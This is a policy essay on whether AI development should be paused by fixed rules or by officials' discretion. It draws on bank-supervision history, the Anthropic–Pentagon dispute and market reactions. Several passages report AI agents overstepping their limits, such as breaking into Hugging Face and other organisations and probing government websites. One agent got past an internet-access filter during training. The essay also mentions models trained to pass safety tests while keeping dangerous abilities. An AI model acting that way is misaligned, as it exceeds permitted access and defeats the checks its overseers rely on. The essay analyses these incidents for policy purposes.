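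Delays in closing 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 may have cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 per cent of the total cost of closing them, according to an estimate by Cole and White (2017) in *When time is not on our side*. The estimate depends on a stricter measure of solvency that they proposed themselves. On average, the banks had crossed the thresholds based on that measure 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University.

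Who supervised a bank also mattered, even though the rule was the same for every bank. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studies banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. Federal examiners tend to be stricter, and whether a bank had federal or state examiners early in the crisis was close to random. Among the banks that failed, those with federal examiners at that point closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The drawback of this strictness was that these banks also lent less, including in kinds of lending that had lower default rates during the crisis.

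The rule still had some benefits. Supervisors told GAO that it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. FDIC officials also said that banks often held more capital than required to stay clear of the thresholds. This supports the claim that a credible threat changes behaviour before anyone has to carry it out.

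The same weakness reappeared in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO found that supervisors had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions to make them fix the problems. It also found that supervisors began work on an action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed. Both banks had strong capital measures in 2022, so the mandatory rule did not apply.

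For AI, this suggests that a rule needs a trigger that is met before serious harm occurs. A law that requires a pause after a model has caused ten deaths might work as written and still impose the pause too late. It also suggests that whoever measures the trigger keeps much of the power that the rule was supposed to remove. Banks supply the accounts used to calculate their capital ratios, and AI developers run many of the tests of what their models can do.

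### Whether the argument fits AI

The threat of a pause guides developers only if they know how to avoid one. The June order gave developers good reason to believe that the US government would intervene, but without a published test they could not tell which safeguards would prevent intervention. Banks, by contrast, could hold extra capital because they knew the ratio that would trigger intervention.

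The June order also suggests that officials do not always want to wait. The day after Amazon's report, they demanded that Anthropic withdraw its models, while customers could still turn to other developers. A halt across the industry would be harder to order. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Officials may therefore be too quick to stop one company and too slow to stop several, and a fixed rule could correct both errors.

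A rule removes the choice to wait only if whoever it binds cannot easily change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can have good reasons for such a change, but outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no way to hold Anthropic to it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) had counted firm commitments to halt among the strengths of the leading developers' policies.

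Mengesha suggests making such promises costlier to break. Developers, cloud companies and public agencies would file plans with a public registry, saying what they would do if certain events occurred. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if the event happened and they failed to act. In the earlier example, pausing costs the developer 25, so the bond would have to exceed 25. For a leading model, the bond could be billions of dollars. A company that expected to break its promise would probably not volunteer to post one.

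### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work later in the year, although no government had ordered it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

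Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the decision with the company.

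Published thresholds probably did not require most of these pauses. The thresholds in the companies' policies mainly concern what a model can do, whereas these pauses followed things that models had done. The closest case came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. However, OpenAI had written the framework and assessed the model itself.

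These pauses show that developers will sometimes stop without being forced to, even when it delays their work. But they are weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause after a bad test result. A break-in at another company leaves a developer with angry victims, press coverage and a security hole to fix. A commitment made in advance would matter most after a worrying result in a private test, when the developer may face none of these pressures.

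### The case for discretion

A rule can cover only dangers that its writers anticipated. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers but then fails to improve itself. It is unclear whether this is an emergency, and existing company policies have no explicit trigger for it. A person with discretion could look at the details and decide.

Published thresholds also give developers a reason to stop just short of them. Sometimes this is the rule's purpose, since a model that cannot write dangerous attack code is safer than one that can. But it is a problem if a developer trains a model to pass the test without removing the ability. Alaga and Schuett treat this as a major obstacle in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to stop work together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. They add that the model a developer submits for testing may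 differ from the one it later sells, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Fixed thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 computing operations, can go out of date as well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about a third as many next year and fall below the threshold.

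The opposite mistake is to stop harmless models. In the example of the developer and its safeguards, the rule cost society 10 because no safeguarded model triggered a pause. Suppose instead that the test wrongly stops a fifth of safeguarded models. The expected cost rises to 10 plus a fifth of 40, or 18, which is still less than the 30 expected when officials are free to do nothing. If the test stops more than half of safeguarded models, the rule becomes the worse option. False alarms also reduce trust in the test, and Mengesha expects them to create pressure for weaker standards.

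Developers may also prefer vague rules out of self-interest, because a company that never says exactly when it would stop keeps its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A call for flexibility can reflect real uncertainty about the danger, a wish to avoid ever having to pause, or both.

### Making a rule harder to game

Using several tests makes a rule harder to evade. When GAO added measures such as bad loans and ready cash to its analysis, it could better identify the banks that had failed without crossing a capital threshold. But if any one test can trigger a pause, adding tests also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of five tests catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones. If the tests make mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

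| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 50% | 2% |
| Any of five tests | 97% | 9.6% |
| At least two of five tests | 81% | 0.4% |

Requiring two failures does better than a single test on both counts, and a developer would have to fool at least four of the five tests to avoid intervention. Real tests would do less well, because a model that hides an ability in one hacking test will probably hide it in another. The five tests should therefore examine the model in different ways, such as timed tasks, attempts by human experts to misuse it, and analysis of its internal workings.

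Unpublished test items can also help. The regulator would publish the ability that counts as dangerous and the score that triggers a pause, but keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. Alaga and Schuett recommend private test sets and long evaluations in which people change the tasks as they go. The classified criteria in the executive order of 2 June, by contrast, hide the standard itself. A developer that disputes a result would have to take the regulator's word for it unless an independent expert could see the tasks.

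An expiry date limits the damage from a threshold that turns out to be wrong. If each threshold lapsed after a year unless the regulator renewed it, officials would have to check whether it still made sense. But a developer could delay the renewal and release a model after the threshold lapsed. Keeping the old threshold in force for a few more months while officials finish their review would reduce this risk, but it would also prolong a harmful threshold.

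A residual emergency power would cover dangers that the tests miss. The bank law gave supervisors a similar power to downgrade a bank for unsafe practices even if its capital looked healthy. It also let them set standards for management and loan quality, but GAO found that they made limited use of this authority. An emergency power for AI might go unused in the same way, because whoever holds it would still be tempted to wait.

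A modest remedy would be to make officials explain in writing why they did not act on a serious warning. The bank law required written reasons from supervisors who left a bank open past the 90-day deadline. GAO has gone further and asked Congress to consider triggers, based on measures other than capital, that would force supervisors to act early.

### Promises while rivals continue

Even a developer that sincerely wants to pause may not do so if its competitors carry on. Suppose each of two developers values the outcome at 3 if both pause, 2 if both continue, 4 if it alone continues and 0 if it alone pauses. Continuing is better for each whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2, although both would prefer to pause together.

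In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. A pause by one company might also do little for safety if a less careful rival then took the lead.

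A conditional promise avoids part of this problem. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could keep that promise without falling behind them, so the promise is more believable than one to stop alone. But it depends on developers being able to check whether their rivals have paused. In the example, if the chance that a rival secretly continues is above one in three, the expected value of pausing falls below 2, and the developer does better by continuing.

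Alaga and Schuett describe how developers could pause together:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and offering that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers hear of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The first developer investigates the failure, possibly with outside help, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

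The main benefit is that a developer can report a dangerous result without giving its rivals the lead. Each developer also has a reason to care about the others' safety, since one failure stops them all. But a company might want to trigger a pause to catch up with its rivals or to protect its lead. Developers could also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, which might cause a sudden jump in ability when it ended.

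### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes a coordinated pause risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering any justification. A coordinated pause is an agreement between competitors to stop making and releasing products. Felstead points out that the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

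Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, since many of the people at risk would never have dealt with the companies. But a developer's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss.

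The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each developer decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. A contract between developers carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test everyone's models and tell the other developers when one developer's model failed. Alaga and Schuett favour this option for now and hope that using a third party would ease the legal concerns, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead thinks it is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output.

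A law requiring all developers to pause at a stated threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to pause. It would also be harder to abandon than Anthropic's pledge, which the company could drop by revising its own policy.

### Promises between countries

A national law would not bind developers abroad. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully, partly because export controls limited their access to advanced chips. That is less reassuring now, because Axios has reported that Chinese models with openly available weights are closing the gap. A government might therefore break its promise to stop its own developers for the same reason a company would, which is fear of falling behind competitors.

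Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, argues that lasting restraint requires countries to be able to check on one another. He would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let other countries verify compliance. The plan is demanding, and governments may refuse parts of it, such as letting foreign inspectors into military sites. Without that access, inspectors could not rule out a hidden training run.

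The timing of a pause affects whether anyone can verify it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are fairly hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. Its developer can delete it, but cannot easily prove to another country that no copies remain. If countries wait to pause until a finished model proves dangerous, they may no longer be able to check whether the others have stopped using it.

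## Whether a standing power is easier to abuse

A law that lets officials pause dangerous models also gives them a way to punish a company they dislike. Critics disagree about which kind of power makes this easier. Some argue that improvised orders invite favouritism, because without a standard nobody can show that officials treated two similar models differently. Others argue that a permanent power makes extraordinary control routine, and that officials will eventually use it for purposes lawmakers never intended.

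The US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic before it restricted the company's models in June 2026, and that dispute offers some evidence for both views.

### The supply-chain-risk label

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

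The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

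The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to bring separate challenges because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under the 2018 law.

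The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request in November.

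### Evidence for and against retaliation

Several facts suggest that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them. They acted the day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Officials had recorded no such risk before the dispute became public, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

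Officials also did not act as if they thought the company was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government offered no evidence against this. The ban also applied to agencies with no role in national security.

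There is also evidence that the ban was not retaliation for Anthropic's public advocacy. Anthropic had refused a term that the Pentagon wanted in every AI contract, and the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Pentagon had not retaliated during years of advocacy, and it kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The appeals court therefore found no causal link between the advocacy and the ban, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

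The fear of interference also had some basis in how Anthropic builds its models. It trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and in 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

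The courts drew opposite conclusions from the continued negotiations. The court in California thought that officials would not have pursued a deal with a company they considered an enemy. The appeals court thought that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions would not have kept negotiating after it published them. The two motives are hard to separate because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised it publicly at about the same time. Comparing Anthropic with a company that had refused in private would help, but Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

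### How an unexplained order signals hostility

After this dispute, people had two reasonable explanations for the June order. Officials might have found a danger in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or they might have wanted to hurt Anthropic. The order could make both seem more likely than before.

In the earlier example of pauses based on private evidence, 5 per cent of models are dangerous, and officials stop 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of safe ones. The table uses the same figures, except that officials stop 10 per cent of safe models when they want to punish the developer. It compares a company on good terms with officials and one in an open dispute with them.

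| | Good terms | Open dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that officials are hostile, before the order | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that officials are hostile, after the order | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, before the order | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after the order | 60% | 41% |

An order to restrict a model is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous when officials are already in a dispute with its developer. If the model is dangerous, some customers will wrongly dismiss the order as political.

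Official hostility is also harder to repair than a technical flaw. A developer can fix a jailbreak and show the result to a tester, but the fix will not persuade customers that officials will leave the developer's next model alone. After the February measures, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many worried about repercussions from being associated with it.

A published test would mostly remove this second signal. If every developer takes the same test and failing it automatically leads to a pause, people can learn little from a failed test about whether officials like the company. But officials could still choose a test they expect a particular company to fail.

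It is unclear whether the June order was retaliation. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, and Lutnick's letter gave no technical standard. But a different department issued the order, it followed a report from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. The order's motive would be much easier to judge if officials had published their evidence in June.

### When officials use a power for other purposes

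The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes giving an agency discretion to decide when a model is safe enough to release. It expects such an agency to become politicised and to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. It argues that the Food and Drug Administration could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and that an AI agency could do the same to a disfavoured developer's model. Cato considers the risk greater for AI because people use models to produce speech. Cato took a side in the Anthropic dispute when it joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the company.

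Cato's criticism of the government's informal vetting in June nevertheless supports the case against improvised orders. Cato called the vetting a licensing system in disguise and considered it worse in some ways than formal licensing. A drug regulator must decide on technical grounds and give the company due process, whereas officials in June could pick whichever legal tool was available, such as export controls or the supply-chain label. Cato wants Congress to replace the informal vetting with a statute that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on regulators.

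But Hegseth did have a statute, the 2010 law, which required him to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. He announced the designation before completing these steps. The California court could check his conduct against the requirements, and the government conceded making procedural errors. The written procedure did not prevent a hasty decision, but it gave Anthropic much stronger grounds to challenge it.

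The laws also show how far a standing power can stretch. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the 2010 law described sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", but in 2026 Hegseth used the law against an American company after a contract dispute. The appeals court stretched the 2018 law further by reading "manipulate" to cover changes made without any bad motive. The National Law Review warns that officials could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, also thought the court's reading was too broad.

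How easily a standing power can be abused therefore depends heavily on its wording. Two courts considered much the same conduct, and one concluded that a law about adversaries did not cover it, while the other concluded that a law about manipulation did. The comparison is imperfect because the courts also disagreed about retaliation. Still, a law that let officials pause any model that might "affect national security" would probably do little to limit them, even if it carefully specified which official was in charge.

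In a separate essay, the Cato Institute looks at state governors. Many states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks but included any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declared an AI emergency under such a law could suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. Cato accepts that AI could cause a real emergency. It proposes four limits:

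- **An objective trigger.** The governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's own warning would not be enough.
- **Legislative approval.** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
- **A fixed duration.** Each renewal would require another vote and new evidence.
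- **A narrow scope.** The law would list the measures available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

Cato bases these proposals partly on the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits. Cato complains that these reforms were needlessly partisan because they came only after governors had used the powers. Legislators who set limits before an AI emergency would not know which party they would be restraining.

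### Ackerman's rising majority

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of renewal (Ackerman 2004). The executive could respond to an attack immediately, but the legislature would soon have to approve the emergency, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. Emergency powers would therefore end unless support for them kept growing.

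Suppose the US government pauses a model on 1 March. If Congress approves within 14 days, the pause can last 30 days, and each renewal adds another 30. The majorities in the table are illustrative and are calculated as if all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote. The Senate would hold similar votes.

| Decision | Deadline | Share needed | House votes needed | Votes that would end the pause |
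|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 15 March | More than half | 218 | 218 |
| First renewal | 31 March | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Second renewal | 30 April | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Third renewal | 30 May | 80% | 348 | 88 |

If a president paused a model to punish a critic, members of the president's party might approve the first 30 days. By the end of May the president would need most of the opposition as well. Needing those votes protects a disfavoured company much better than a simple majority at every renewal, which would let a loyal party extend the pause indefinitely.

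The weakness is that a dangerous model does not become safer with time. The threat and the public's fear may fade after a terrorist attack, but a model that could help someone build a weapon in March can still do so in May unless the developer has added safeguards. Under the rule in the table, a fifth of the House could put the model back on the market, and the developer would have a strong reason to lobby those 88 members.

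A possible solution is to use the emergency power only until an ordinary process can take over. Congress might allow one renewal, giving officials 60 days to test the model. If they still thought it dangerous, they would have to restrict it under a permanent law with published criteria and a right of appeal. This would work only if such a law existed when the emergency began.

### Whether legislatures and courts will stop an abuse

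The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legislatures and courts can do much to control a government during an emergency. They argue that legislators and judges usually defer because they know officials have more information and can act faster, and because they fear the consequences of obstructing a necessary measure. Vermeule criticizes Ackerman's plan itself in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011).

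If officials say that secret tests show the model can attack power stations, a member of Congress deciding by 15 March whether to extend the 30-day pause will probably vote to extend it, even if the evidence is weak. Voters will blame the member if he or she votes to end the pause and an attack follows. If the pause was unnecessary, the loss falls mainly on the developer and its customers.

Ackerman's rule partly answers this, because a minority is enough to block an extension. But if the rule were in an ordinary US statute, Congress could override it by passing another statute. A majority frightened enough to want a longer pause may do that rather than let the pause end. Putting the rule in the Constitution would prevent this but would be extremely difficult.

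The courts' record in the Anthropic dispute is mixed. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a conflict. This is close to what Posner and Vermeule would predict. But the California court had blocked the February measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government did not ask for an emergency stay.

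Even 17 days is a long time when a pause lasts only 30. If the developer took three days to sue over the pause that began on 1 March, a court that took 17 days would rule on 21 March, with ten days left. The ruling could prevent a renewal, but the developer would already have lost most of the month.

Judges sometimes become more willing to rule against the executive later. Since 2018 the full D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. The Michigan ruling also shows that courts can limit emergency powers while a crisis continues. So the objection is strongest in the first few weeks of an emergency. This makes a short automatic expiry more dependable than a vote or a lawsuit, because the pause ends even if nobody dares to oppose it.

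### Safeguards for a routine power

If every new model faces a 30-day pause before release, Congress cannot sensibly vote on each pause, because members would soon approve them without reading about them. A routine power therefore needs rules that work the same way each time.

The first is **published criteria**. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training finishes, whether officials will review its model. Governments have done this with other sensitive technology. For example, export rules stated the length of encryption keys that required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI agency could also publish its criteria for review without revealing how it assesses models.

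Equal treatment is much easier to check when officials use a power often. Suppose an agency extends a fifth of all its reviews and claims that the company's identity makes no difference. If it extended all of one developer's last five reviews, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 3,000. The agency might have a good explanation, such as that the developer's models are riskier, but it would have to give one. An emergency power that officials use once in ten years leaves no such pattern to examine.

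Frequent use also gives officials more chances to apply pressure. A developer that needs approval for every release might stop criticising the government to avoid delays. Statistics can reveal unfair decisions, but no record would show this self-censorship, because the agency would approve the model on time.

De Mooy would therefore limit officials' choices. Each review would end in one of a few outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a delay of fixed length, and officials would explain the result in writing. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, as under OpenAI's plan, so officials could not punish a company by doing nothing. Developers could appeal decisions to a different authority. Officials would also publish yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews.

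The review under the executive order of 2 June lacks most of these protections. According to De Mooy, the White House now says it will keep the framework secret. About 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A company left off the list cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections.

### Safeguards for an emergency power

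Published criteria help less in an emergency, because officials may face a danger nobody has described. Officials also have difficulty showing equal treatment when there is only one case, although they can test whether rival models have the same flaw. An appeal may come too late to prevent serious losses. The main protections therefore have to limit how long officials can act before someone else reviews their reasons.

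Each order should have an expiry date, and officials should not be able to get around it by issuing a nearly identical order. Renewal votes make legislators share responsibility for continuing a pause, but they work best if legislators receive new evidence and renewal requires opposition votes.

Every emergency pause should be reviewed afterward, even if it ends before a court can rule. An inspector general could examine the secret evidence, check whether officials tested similar models from other developers, and publish as much as possible. Officials who expected this would have a reason to keep proper records. A review would do little for a company that had already lost its customers, and the prospect of one might deter an honest official from acting on uncertain evidence. Reviewers should therefore consider what officials knew when they acted, not only whether the model turned out to be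 dangerous.

Routine and emergency powers should also differ in when the developer gets a hearing. In California, the court thought Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, partly because the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models. The appeals court accepted a hearing afterwards because officials needed to act quickly. Before a routine release, officials can hear the developer first with little disruption, since nobody is using the model yet. In an emergency, they may have to pause the model first, but even a phone call about the technical details could reveal a basic misunderstanding.

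## How markets respond to expected and unexpected interventions

A developer that gets a hearing only after its model goes offline loses sales while it waits. Its shareholders may lose much more, because the price of a share depends on what investors expect the company to earn over many years. The lost sales can reduce that price, and it may fall further if the intervention leads investors to decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought or will arrive later, or that the government is more likely to act again.

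These channels should affect other companies' shares differently.

| Channel | Paused developer | Rival developers | Chipmakers | When the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Down | Up, as customers switch | Little change | Most of the loss stops |
| AI seems more dangerous or delayed | Down | Down, if their models are similar | Down | Loss remains unless tests reassure investors |
| Government seems more likely to act again | Down | Down at home, up abroad | Down somewhat | Loss remains |

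A scheduled review of every model works mainly through lost sales, because investors learn nothing from a delay they expected. An unexpected order can work through all three channels at once.

### Whether a scheduled review is cheaper

To test Rasser's argument that companies can plan for a known delay, suppose a model earns $10 million a day. A 30-day review before release would cost its developer up to $300 million. Suppose also that, without the review, there is a 20 per cent chance that officials later shut the model down for 18 days, the length of the June controls. That shutdown would cost $180 million in sales, so the expected cost is $36 million.

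The review is therefore more than eight times as expensive in lost sales alone, although investors can price it more easily. Even a certain 18-day shutdown would cost a developer less than a 30-day delay.

The review costs less if it overlaps with testing the developer would do anyway, because only the extra days delay sales. In this example, the overlap would have to cover all but 3.6 of the 30 days. Rasser expects much of the period to overlap, but if 15 days overlap, the review still costs $150 million.

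Surprise could also cause other large losses, for example if customers leave for good or the developer has to sell new shares at a lower price. If surprise adds $500 million to the cost of each shutdown, the average cost rises to 20 per cent of $680 million, or $136 million. The break-even delay is then 13.6 days.

This assumes that the review prevents every later shutdown. That is optimistic, since weeks of testing before release did not prevent the Fable 5 shutdown. The table also shows the break-even delay if a review only reduces the chance of a shutdown from 20 to 5 per cent.

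| Further loss caused by surprise | Break-even delay if review prevents all shutdowns | Break-even delay if the chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 days | 2.7 days |
| $500 million | 13.6 days | 10.2 days |
| $1 billion | 23.6 days | 17.7 days |
| $1.32 billion | 30 days | 22.5 days |
| $2 billion | 43.6 days | 32.7 days |

The $300 million is an upper limit because a delay may only postpone sales. Suppose the model would sell for 300 days before a better one replaced it. If the replacement arrives on a fixed date, a 30-day delay removes a tenth of the model's sales. But if every developer faces the same review, the replacement may also arrive 30 days late. The developer then earns the same $3 billion a month later, which costs about $25 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. That is less than the $36 million average cost of a shutdown. The $25 million figure applies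 only if the main competitors face the review too, since a Chinese developer outside it could take the sales in the meantime.

Investors can price a rare event if they know roughly how often it happens and how long it lasts, as insurers do with floods. They could not do this for the June order because they knew neither the standard for issuing it nor its likely length. A law that set out both would make emergency orders much easier to price without delaying any release. The pricing argument therefore supports setting powers out in advance more strongly than it supports using them regularly.

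Whether surprise could plausibly add $1.32 billion depends on the company's size. *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, or $184 million a day. The imagined model would provide about 5 per cent of that revenue. The $1.32 billion is about a week of the whole company's revenue. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a fall of only 0.13 per cent in its value would cost shareholders as much.

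### The June order and the price of Anthropic

Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded in June, but traders could bet on their future price through a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026) reported that the contract fell 3.7 per cent to about $1,627 the day after the order.

Lost sales could explain only a small part of a similar fall in the value of the whole company. Investors had valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in late May, according to Smalera (2026), an editor at the private-share broker Augment, so a 3.7 per cent fall would have been about $36 billion. The company was earning about $127 million a day that quarter. Losing every sale for 18 days would have cost it about $2.3 billion, and its older models kept running.

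But the contract is a poor measure of Anthropic's value. Traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, so a few of them could have moved the price. The contract had also traded above $1,800 after the launch of Fable 5, so it had already fallen by at least 6 per cent before the 3.7 per cent drop.

The price is even harder to interpret because SpaceX's shares began trading on the day of the order and closed up 19 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*. That success might have raised hopes for Anthropic's own listing, or it might have drawn traders' money away from the Anthropic contract.

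The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to separate the effect of the order from other news. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), a forecaster updated a financial model of Anthropic six days after the order. The central forecast for Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX had listed at a high price. But the forecaster became more worried about bad outcomes, and lowered the value that Anthropic had a 10 per cent chance of falling below from $750 billion to $627 billion.

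When the government lifted the order, the forecaster raised that low estimate to about $720 billion, reversing about three-quarters of the fall. The forecaster left the rest in place because investors now knew that officials could switch off the company's best product. This would be expected if the third channel outlasts the shutdown, but it is one forecaster's judgement and only weak evidence of what investors were willing to pay.

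The government's action might also have changed other developers' behavior. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum said that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. He expected a truce between Anthropic and the government within 48 hours and another confrontation six weeks later. The truce took much longer, which illustrates how hard the order was to price, even for people who follow the industry.

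### Anthropic's listing

The order came about two weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that it is hard to list a company at nearly $1 trillion while one of its main products is off the market. Anthropic wanted investors to pay for its lead over weaker models, so it may have made the listing harder by arguing that those models could find the same flaws.

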